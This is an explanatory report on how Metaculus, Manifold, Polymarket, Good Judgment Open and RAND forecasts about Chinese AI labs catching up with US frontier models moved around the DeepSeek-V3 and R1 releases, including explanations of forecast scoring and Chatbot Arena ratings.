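# Metaculus forecasts on Chinese labs matching US frontier models, before and after DeepSeek

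## How Metaculus forecasts work, and what DeepSeek released

Metaculus is a forecasting website where people, and in recent years AI systems, give probabilities for future events. Since 2023 it has hosted questions on whether Chinese AI labs would match or beat the leading US models by a set date. The leading models at any given time are called frontier models, though some questions use a fixed threshold instead. Through 2023 and most of 2024, the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built the frontier models, and everyone else compared their own models to these.

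DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. Both models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, and on several tests they matched US models that were available only through their makers' own services. This report compares Metaculus forecasts from before and after the two releases. Understanding those forecasts requires knowing how Metaculus combines and scores them, and how the Chatbot Arena leaderboard works, because some of the questions used it as their measure.

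### Questions and the community prediction

Any registered user can propose a question. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them, and Metaculus staff write many questions themselves. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding its answer. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and they take precedence over the page's background text if the two conflict. For example, a question's title might be about whether a Chinese lab will "match" a US model, while its criteria require one particular score on one particular test. A careful forecaster predicts whether the criteria will be met.

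On a yes-or-no question, the forecaster sets a probability between 0.1% and 99.9% and can revise or withdraw it until the question closes. On a question that asks for a number or a date, the forecaster spreads probability over a range of values. Once the outcome is known, the site's administrators resolve the question. They can also resolve it as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question's wording does not fit them. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count toward anyone's score. If a source that the criteria rely on goes out of date, the administrators look for a working equivalent unless the question rules that out. This policy is useful for questions tied to a leaderboard that has changed its name twice.

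The number that outsiders quote is the community prediction, a median of the forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The usual formula orders the forecasters from the oldest standing forecast (n = 1) to the newest and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n. The community prediction is the value with half the total weight on either side. With 100 forecasters, the latest twelve or thirteen hold half the weight. A dozen people who update their forecasts after a big piece of news can therefore move the number a long way, while one extreme forecast hardly moves it. The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age in days, so the number stays the same until someone makes a new forecast, however old the existing ones are.

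Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. It also excludes bots' forecasts from the prediction by default.

Metaculus users make forecasts without staking money. Their incentives are leaderboards, some cash prizes and the pleasure of being right. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, by contrast, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the site's community prediction as well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. That claim covers the whole site, and a crowd can be well calibrated across thousands of questions but still lean one way on a narrow subject such as Chinese AI.

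### How Metaculus scores a forecast

The baseline score compares a forecast with a coin flip. For a yes-or-no question the formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose a question asks whether a Chinese model will top some leaderboard before the end of the year, and a forecaster puts it at 80%. If it happens, p is 0.8, its base-2 logarithm is about −0.32, and the score is about 68. If it does not happen, p is 0.2 and the score is about −132. A forecast of 50% earns zero either way.

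The penalty for a confident miss is much larger than the reward for a confident hit so that forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance expects to earn 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about 28 points, by forecasting 80%. Forecasting 90% instead would lower the expected score to about 21.

Metaculus averages the score over the planned lifetime of the question. Time before a person's first forecast counts as zero, as does time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. If the question above opened on 1 January and resolved Yes at the end of June, someone who forecast 80% from the first day would get about 34 points instead of 68. This can mislead people on questions of the form "will it happen by this date?", where usually only a Yes can arrive early, because a small positive score may belong to someone who was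 right from the start.

Coverage is the share of a question's planned lifetime during which a person had a forecast standing, so someone who joins halfway through can reach at most 50%. The peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and that of each other forecaster. The peer scores on any question add up to zero. The Brier score, which is common on other platforms, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. An 80% forecast that comes true scores 0.04, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Across all questions that resolved in 2021, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108.

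Metaculus warns that a score on a single question carries little information, and that only totals over many questions are of much use. There are few questions on Chinese labs, so the warning fully applies to them.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into an Arena Score

Chatbot Arena started in spring 2023 as an academic project centred at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, and on 28 January 2026 it announced its current name, Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers side by side from two models that the site has picked. The visitor then votes for either answer, calls a tie, or rejects both, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site identifies the models only after the visitor has chosen.

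*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, so Chinese models were judged mostly by people writing in English.

To get from votes to a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Every model gets one number, R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

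P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the votes cast most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained when the organisers dropped the Elo system familiar from chess. Elo adjusts ratings after each game and gives recent games more influence, which suits players who improve with practice. A released model mostly stays the same, so the organisers could fit the ratings to all the votes at once and ignore their order.

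The resulting number is the Arena Score. The 400 in the formula and the starting value of 1000 in the site's rating code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, are conventions. Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic", a way to make the scores look like chess ratings. Only the differences between models' scores are therefore meaningful.

With a gap of 100 points, people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, or 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), once ties are split evenly. A gap of 20 points gives 53% and a gap of 200 gives 76%. In the table that LMSYS published in December 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo led with 1217 points, and Yi-34B-Chat, from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, had 1102. By the formula, voters comparing those two would have preferred the Chinese model about a third of the time, so a gap that looks large on the leaderboard can be hard to notice in a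 single conversation.

Each score also has a margin of error. In the ranking method that Chiang and colleagues describe, one model ranks above another only if its whole confidence interval lies above the other's, so several models can share a place. A model can therefore hold rank 1 without having the highest score, and a question writer has to choose which condition to use. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that undisclosed private testing let some companies publish only their best result on the leaderboard.

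### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model with 671 billion parameters. Its "mixture-of-experts" design sends each token (a word or word fragment) through only a few specialised parts of the network, so the model uses just 37 billion parameters per token, which saves a great deal of computing. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company stated that this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments.

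DeepSeek compared V3 with two closed US models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. All three were ordinary chat models, which begin answering straight away. OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December.

R1 was DeepSeek's counterpart to o1. The company's researchers started from the base version of V3 and had it attempt problems in mathematics, coding and logic, sixteen times each. A program checked the final answers, and training made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average for their problem. The researchers did not tell the model how to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this method alone raised the score of a first version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to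 77.9% on a mathematics competition. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. For R1 itself, the researchers added example conversations and further rounds of training to make the output clearer and more useful outside mathematics and code.

The same paper compares R1's results with those of V3, o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of its benchmarks are fairly representative: AIME 2024, a competition for strong US high-school students; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models have to fix real software bugs. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

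| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |

V3 was well ahead of GPT-4o and Claude in competition mathematics and behind Claude on science and software. R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and software and about four points behind on science. Whether these results count as "matching" depends on the benchmark, and R1's 0.6-point lead on AIME is less than one problem on a test of thirty. DeepSeek ran its own evaluations but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so the two companies' figures do not come from the same test run.

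These results are from the winter of 2024–25, and newer models have long since passed all of them. At the time, they showed an open-weight Chinese model roughly level with the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling, about five weeks after the date of the o1 version in the table. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that on 24 January 2025, R1 also tied for first with o1 and an experimental Google model on the version of the Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for answer length and formatting.

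Within days of R1's release, DeepSeek's free chat app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many expensive chips. The fall erased nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

This report also refers to two other Chinese model families, Qwen and Kimi. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen, which includes many open-weight models. DeepSeek compared V3 with one of them. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and its later model Kimi K3 is relevant to how the forecasts turned out.

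## What counted as matching the US frontier

Forecasting questions about Chinese labs catching up used four tests, and a lab could pass one while failing another. From roughly easiest to hardest, the tests required a Chinese lab to pass a fixed threshold, rank near the top of a leaderboard, outscore a particular US lab, or trail the US by no more than a certain number of months.

### Four tests of different difficulty

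Models everywhere keep growing, so passing a fixed threshold is mostly a matter of time. A high leaderboard place is harder to reach because the US labs keep releasing models too, but a Chinese model can be "near the top" with several US models above it. Kalshi's *Chinese LLM ranked in the top ten in 2024?* (2024) opened on 10 February 2024 and closed six days later because Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-Chat had made the list. Metaculus later asked about the top three, a much harder target. By mid-2026, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, Chinese models had reached the top five on broad leaderboards, but none had taken first place and held it.

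Metaculus's Arena questions in March 2025 were about outscoring a named US lab, which is usually even harder, though it depends on the lab. In the Arena table for 17 April 2025, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the top five models came from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had none, so outscoring it was easier at that moment than reaching the top five.

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of lab. *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance by February 2025?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, required a Chinese model to tie or beat OpenAI's o3 on any one of six benchmarks, using the results OpenAI had announced on 20 December 2024. Those results included 96.7% on AIME 2024, 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-R1 was level with o1 on two of those three tests but fell between 16 and 23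 points short of o3 on all three. R1 could therefore count as matching OpenAI's frontier or falling well short of it in the same month, depending on whether the question writer had picked o1, which OpenAI was selling, or o3, which it had just announced.

Some questions, such as Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), are about months of delay, so their difficulty depends on how long a delay is allowed. A lab can be a year behind without coming near the top of any leaderboard. Being zero months behind is the most demanding test of all, because the lab has to keep pace with whichever US lab is ahead at the time.

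### The threshold questions

Metaculus's two threshold questions on China had both resolved Yes before most people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. The Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, asked about labs. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) asked about models. The table also includes an older relative by PeterWildeford (2023), in *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?*

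| Subject of the question | Opened | Community prediction | Forecasters | Resolved Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab in a non-democracy before 2026 | 2 May 2023 | 85% | 43 | 6 September 2023 |
| Frontier lab in China before 2026 | 30 May 2023 | 83% | 158 | 28 May 2024 |
| Frontier Chinese model before 2027 | 11 January 2024 | 81% | 37 | 15 February 2024 |

There was little disagreement behind these numbers. The middle half of forecasts on the Chinese lab ran from 72% to 90%, as Metaculus' *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* records, and on the Chinese model from 65% to 90%, according to Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?*

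The lab question's resolution criteria seem to have defined "frontier" by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This is an inference, based mainly on Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), which opened on the same day as the lab question and resolved to the same date, 28 May 2024. Its threshold was 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The median forecast from its 14 forecasters was 3 July 2024, about five weeks after the resolution date.

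Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing* copied another question from the same family. That question lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier labs of April 2023. It gives Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as examples of labs that would join them with about ten times more training compute. These lists are also consistent with a compute threshold well below the level of the best model at the time.

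It is less clear whether the bar stayed fixed. Forecasters on *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) expected about six such labs, which is a low number for a bar at a tenth of GPT-4. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* explains that a fixed compute threshold captures more new models each year, while a threshold set relative to the largest training run captures a fairly stable number. Six labs would therefore make more sense under a relative definition. The shared resolution date suggests instead that the bar stayed at its 2023 level, and it is more direct evidence for the China question.

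It is uncertain which lab met the standard in May 2024. The lab that settled the non-democracy question in September 2023 was presumably not Chinese, because the China question stayed open for almost nine more months.

The question about a Chinese model came from a different project, Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023), a tournament meant to inform US policy. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote the tournament's questions, and this one was in the second round. It was due to run for almost three years but lasted five weeks. A companion question, Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained by a Chinese firm* (2024), was about whether a Chinese frontier model had used US cloud computing, and it resolved No. Metaculus would normally have annulled that question if no Chinese firm had trained a frontier model before 2025, so the administrators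 evidently still counted the condition as met.

It is also unclear which model settled the main question. It may have been Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, but the only evidence is that this model settled Kalshi's top-ten market in the same week. According to Metaculus, China had a frontier model in February 2024 but no frontier lab until late May, so either the model and lab questions used slightly different definitions or the administrators applied the definition differently.

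DeepSeek released V3 seven months after the lab question resolved and ten months after the model question did. Nobody could forecast on either question by then, so the 83% and 81% shown on Metaculus are not reactions to V3 or to the "DeepSeek shock" of January 2025.

Even if the questions had still been open, a compute threshold would have been a poor way to detect what was new about DeepSeek, which was how little compute it used for the performance it got. Using less compute only makes a model look less advanced by that measure. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have passed a threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁴, but not by much, and it used only about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. On the day of the release, Willison (2024)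 quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought V3 looked stronger than Meta's Llama 3 405B after about one-eleventh of the GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* likewise places DeepSeek close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks, with a fraction of the training compute.

### What "ranked first" can mean

Leaderboard questions measure performance directly, but they have problems too. Metaculus' *Will a Gemini model be ranked #1 overall on the Chatbot Arena* (2025) opened and closed on 14 June 2025 and concerned the ranking at the end of that month. The 81 forecasters gave Google's Gemini a 69.6% chance, with the middle half of forecasts between 35% and 80%. Google had been in first place on 27 May with a score of 1446. Metaculus later annulled the question. The reason is unclear and may have had nothing to do with the leaderboard, but "ranked #1 overall" can be read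 in several ways.

Ties are one problem. The following day, Metaculus' *Will an OpenAI model be ranked #1 overall on the Chatbot Arena* (2025) drew a community prediction of 35%. The two forecasts add up to 104.6%, before counting any other company. The total can exceed 100% only if two companies can share first place, although a small excess could also come from slightly different groups of people forecasting a day apart.

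The table that Willison reproduced from April 2025 has a worse case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place with 1439 points, and four models shared rank 2:

| Model | Arena Score | Margin of error | Rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1407 | +6/−6 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok-3-Preview | 1402 | +5/−3 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4.5-Preview | 1398 | +5/−6 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Preview | 1392 | +10/−13 | 2 | 4 |

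Gemini 2.5 Flash had the fifth-highest score but the second-highest rank, because it had only 3,325 votes and therefore a wide margin of error. The top of its range, 1402, just overlapped the bottom of ChatGPT-4o's, 1401. With a margin as narrow as Grok-3's, it would have ranked fourth on the same score. A question about the "top three" could therefore resolve Yes by rank and No by score. New models with few votes are the most likely to rank higher than their scores alone would place them.

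Careful question writers specify in advance how a leaderboard will be read. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, did this in *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025). The rules name the column that counts and break a tie between companies in favour of the higher Arena Score.

The last column of the table shows another choice, whether to adjust the ranking for style. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced style control in August 2024 because voters tend to prefer long answers with plenty of formatting. The method adds answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items to the Bradley-Terry calculation as extra variables, to estimate how a model would do against an answer of similar length and layout. On difficult prompts, the adjustment lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place. In April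 2025 it moved Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from second to fourth, enough to change the answer to a question about whether either model ranked in the top three. By October 2026 the adjusted ranking was the site's default view, according to the benchmark tracker LLM Reference (2026), whereas a question about "the overall leaderboard" written in early 2024 would have meant the unadjusted ranking.

The site also keeps changing in other ways. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new models, methods and leaderboards, including separate leaderboards for web development and for agents. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro joined those two on consecutive days in October 2026. The unit of data needs a definition too. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that every vote in a longer session counts towards the scores, and about 30% of votes come after the first one in a session. A question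 that runs for a year or more needs rules for such changes, or an administrator has to improvise them.

### Unequal testing, and Arena's reply

All this assumes that every lab is scored on the same terms. *The Leaderboard Illusion* disputes that, using data on 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It counts 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested. Many of its authors were at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

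Private testing raises scores through selection. Every measured score is the model's true strength plus some luck, so the best of several scores will, on average, be higher than a typical one, even if all the versions are equally good. The size of the gain is hard to estimate. The paper's simulations give about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

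In another test, on the real site, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the results show how far luck can move a model down the list more than they measure the advantage.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and it promised to mark scores as provisional in some cases of heavy pre-release testing. An 11-point gap is a tiny difference in quality, since voters would prefer the higher-rated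 model about 51.6% of the time. But the four models that shared second place in April 2025 were within 15 points of each other, so a gain of the size LMArena estimates could decide a close forecasting question, particularly one that resolves soon after a release.

The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data, meaning users' prompts and votes, which developers can use for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models had 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, because the paper's figure of just under 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, but the imbalance between individual companies remains. DeepSeek's models and many of Alibaba's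 are open-weight, so Chinese labs were more often in the group that received less data per model.

It is less certain that Arena data helps. In one experiment, raising its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. But LMArena fairly pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge rather than human voters.

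Fresh votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but if a company tests twenty versions and enters the one that Arena's voters genuinely prefer, its higher score will last. LMArena considers this a benefit, because it helps developers find their best models. Willison had criticised the organisers' earlier replies on this point, arguing that a company that can hide its weaker results has every reason to game the ranking. Meta's conduct in April 2025 supports that worry. The company had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned to please voters, and the organisers afterwards added the publicly downloadable version and tightened their rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that tuning a version to land near the top had been "relatively easy" and that the released model ranked lower.

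## How forecasts moved across the DeepSeek releases

No known Metaculus question about Chinese labs catching up was open in both December 2024 and February 2025. The two threshold questions had resolved in the first half of 2024, and Metaculus's questions about Chinese models' Arena Scores date from March 2025. The best available evidence therefore comes from Metaculus questions on related subjects and direct questions on other platforms. On most of these questions, expectations for Chinese labs rose by only a few percentage points around the two releases, if they moved at all.

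### Metaculus questions on neighbouring subjects

For one of these questions, forecasters estimated how many months it would take a Chinese actor to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times GPT-4's training compute, after a Western actor had done so. Forecasting closed on 2 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released V3 and 18 days before it released R1. The median of the 14 forecasts was 11.6 months, according to Metaculus, and the middle half ran from 6.6 to 16.1. V3 gave forecasters little reason to change their estimates, since DeepSeek had used only about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.

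Another question opened in January 2024 and was due to run until the end of 2026, so it was open for both releases. Forecasters estimated the probability that, if a Chinese firm trains a frontier model before 2027, a Chinese firm will have trained one mainly on Chinese chips. The community prediction was 53.8% at some point in 2024, with 22 forecasters, and 71% by October 2024, with 27. It was probably close to 85% in September 2025. A Metaculus question from that month on whether it would be above 85% a week later drew a forecast of 44%, and people who write such questions usually set the threshold near the current value.

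The evidence doesn't support crediting DeepSeek with that last rise. The forecast had already climbed 17 points before V3 while only five more forecasters joined, so it was easy to move. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips and built R1 on V3, so neither model was an example of what the question was about.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI top the Chatbot Arena Leaderboard on December 31, 2025?* was open by mid-January 2025, before R1, and already had 48 forecasters. Ten months later, it had about 1,300 forecasters and a community prediction of 23%. That figure comes from the list of similar questions beside *What will be the difference between the Arena Score of o3 and*, a question by the Metaculus user skmmcj (2025) that opened on 27 January 2025, the day of Nvidia's record loss. Without a value from before R1, it is unknown how far the forecast for OpenAI fell. Even a complete series would be a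 weak proxy for views on China, because Google or xAI, not only DeepSeek, could take first place from OpenAI.

### Which companies forecasters expected to overtake OpenAI

Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* helps with this problem because traders could choose among several companies. The market resolves by the Chatbot Arena ranking and splits the payout if two models tie. In the table, "everyone else" is what remains of 100% after subtracting the five large US developers, so it is an upper limit on the chance traders gave to all Chinese labs combined.

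| Date | OpenAI | Google | xAI, Anthropic and Meta | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2025 | 60% | 16% | 16% | 8% |
| Early April 2025 | 25% | 34% | 31% | 10% |
| July 2025 | 19% | 52% | 22% | 7% |
| December 2025 | 12% | 82% | 4% | 2% |

The January figures date from after V3's release but before R1's. By April, Manifold traders had cut OpenAI's chances by 35 points, and its US rivals had gained 33 of them. Everyone else gained about two, which is within rounding error. Viewed alone, OpenAI's drop could be mistaken for a large DeepSeek effect.

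The January answers included two Chinese companies, SenseTime at 2% and 01.AI at 1.1%. DeepSeek was not among the leading answers, so anyone backing it probably had to buy "Other", at 3%. Alibaba's Qwen was at 1.6% on Manifold in July and at 1% by December.

On 6 December 2024, Good Judgment Open opened a question on which organisation would rank first on 14 November 2025. OpenAI led the leaderboard at the time with 1366 points. The possible answers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and "Another organization", with no Chinese lab named. In April 2025, its forecasters gave OpenAI 37.57%, Google 28.64% and "Another organization" 11.07%. That last figure had barely changed in a month, and it was close to the 10% that Manifold's traders gave everyone else at about the same time.

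An earlier Metaculus question had a similar blind spot. *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab will have a publicly* (2024) was about the best score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Its leading answers were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

On 3 January 2025, between the two releases and eight days after V3, traders staking real money on Polymarket gave Gemini an 83% chance of being the top Arena model at the end of the month, ChatGPT 13% and "Other" 2%. Mousterou (2025), who posted these odds on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, thought they were biased towards the established US companies. He pointed out that "Other" might include Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi, which he called probable future leaders. But the 2% was only for first place four weeks later, so it may have been reasonable even for a trader with high expectations of DeepSeek.

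Small markets gave less consistent numbers. In April 2025, Manifold's *DeepSeek will have the best language model in the world by a* gave DeepSeek an 11% chance of being ahead "by a clear margin" on 1 February 2026. A lead of 90 Arena points would be enough, which means winning about 63% of votes against the next best model. This is much harder than being first, yet the larger market gave all companies outside the big five a combined chance of only about 10% of being first a month before that date. The DeepSeek market had ten traders, so one or two enthusiasts could have set the probability.

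Wording matters as well. In August 2025, a market on whether China would have the best language model by the end of the year stood at 19% on Manifold. Its title does not mention a leaderboard, which leaves more room for argument about what "best" means. In December, a market on whether a Chinese company's chatbot would top the Arena leaderboard at any point in 2025 was at 4%, according to the list of related markets beside Manifold's *Thinking Machines to top Chatbot Arena by EOY 2026?*

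### RAND's question and R1's third place

The closest substitute for the missing Metaculus series comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site run by the US research institute RAND. Its question *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024) opened on 7 October 2024 and was about whether a Chinese organisation's model would hold rank 1, 2 or 3 on Chatbot Arena with the "Overall" category selected. An organisation counted as Chinese if it had its headquarters in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or was at least half owned or controlled from there. The criteria list Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu AI as examples, and DeepSeek also qualified, though it isn't listed.

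| Date | Crowd forecast |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 27–28% |
| Late November 2024 | 24% |
| Close, 23 January 2025 | 30% |

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) lists the late-November consensus as 24%, three points lower than on the afternoon of 31 October. Adding those points back gives an October figure of 27%. Another forecaster's list at RAND Forecasting Initiative shows a drop of four points since early on the morning of 31 October. One of the two forecasters had forecast 4% and the other 25%.

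Each forecast appears to have covered the twelve months after it was made, since both of these forecasts ran from 31 October 2024 to 31 October 2025. Every forecaster therefore had a full year ahead, so the November dip and the later rise reflect changes in opinion or in who was forecasting, rather than the downward drift that tends to occur as a fixed deadline approaches.

The crowd's forecast rose six points from late November to the close. In those two months OpenAI released the full version of o1, DeepSeek released V3 and then R1, and other labs kept updating their models, so DeepSeek's share of the rise is unknown. The final forecast was only two or three points above its level at the end of October.

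Slow updating probably doesn't explain much. The forecasts of 31 October were due to expire after 30 days, on 30 November. If expired forecasts no longer counted, nearly everyone in the final 30% had made or renewed a forecast since V3 came out. Slow updating may matter more for R1, which had been public for three days when the question closed. Many of the standing forecasts must have predated its release.

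On 23 January 2025, day 108, R1 ranked third overall and the question resolved Yes. The criteria used rank rather than score, which may have helped a model with only a few days of votes.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative counted 88 forecasters on the question, compared with an average of 61 on its older questions, and rated their record as better than average, so the 30% did not come from a few careless people. R1's success ended the question immediately, so nobody could forecast on it after 23 January, and the RAND series stops just before the "DeepSeek shock" in the stock market.

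### A fixed score in mathematics

Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math by* did stay open through the shock. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of them, while earlier models had solved around 2%. For the market to resolve Yes, a Chinese developer had to report a higher score by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had to verify it. The score to beat stayed at 25.2% even if o3 later did better.

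| Date | Evidence on the price | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, before R1 | Open offer to buy Yes at 46% | – |
| Undated, after R1 | Open offers to buy Yes at 55% and 60% | – |
| July 2025 | 23% | 85 |
| December 2025 | 15% | 108 |

The first two rows show traders' offers, which give only a rough idea of market prices. An offer to buy Yes at 46% normally stays open only while the price is 46% or higher, because otherwise it would be filled immediately. This suggests that the market was at 46% or higher in January and probably reached 55% or 60% after R1. If so, this is the largest rise for a Chinese lab in any of these forecasts, though the evidence comes from very few traders. By July the price had fallen far below where it started.

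Two traders, AdamK and Fay42, argued over the reasons in the Manifold comments. AdamK, who was buying Yes, thought that o3 had needed little more computing power than o1, and that DeepSeek could probably beat o3's score that year with the chips it already had. He also gave a 75% chance that better algorithms alone would make DeepSeek's training in mathematics at least three times as effective by the end of the year. Fay42, who was betting on No, expected US labs to progress faster than Chinese ones on the hardest benchmarks. Fay42 guessed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and saw US export restrictions as a real threat, but thought they would take time to have an effect because a company needs months to buy, install and use new chips. Fay42 conceded that R1's AIME result was good and that DeepSeek might already have enough computing power for a model like o3.

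Some traders thought that even a capable Chinese model might not be tested on FrontierMath. In January one trader bet on No because Epoch AI might not trust Chinese companies with its unpublished problems. The trader offering to buy Yes at 46% agreed that this was the most likely reason for a No, but thought a Chinese model capable of beating o3's score would very probably exist before 2026. Fay42 added that the test might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Late in the year, another trader expected that nobody would test DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's new mathematics model, on FrontierMath. The fall to 23% in Manifold's July figures and then to 15% therefore reflects traders' views of Chinese models, the chance that Epoch AI would test one, and the shrinking time left.

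### The March 2025 questions and who answered them

By 12 March 2025, Metaculus had questions on whether Chinese models would outscore those of leading US labs on the Arena leaderboard. *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI* (2025) was about the end of that quarter, 19 days later. On 12 March, its community prediction was 26.1%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 20% to 30%. A companion question, *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all xAI*, used the same wording for Elon Musk's AI company. Each question had 32 forecasters.

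Those 32 were very probably bots. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) describes a tournament that Metaculus was running in early 2025 to compare AI forecasters with people. Every weekday, ten questions opened at a random hour and closed at the end of that hour. The entrants were 34 bot makers and 11 bots that Metaculus ran itself on different language models. The OpenAI question opened and closed on the same Wednesday. Metaculus normally leaves bots out of the community prediction, but the settings for this question included them.

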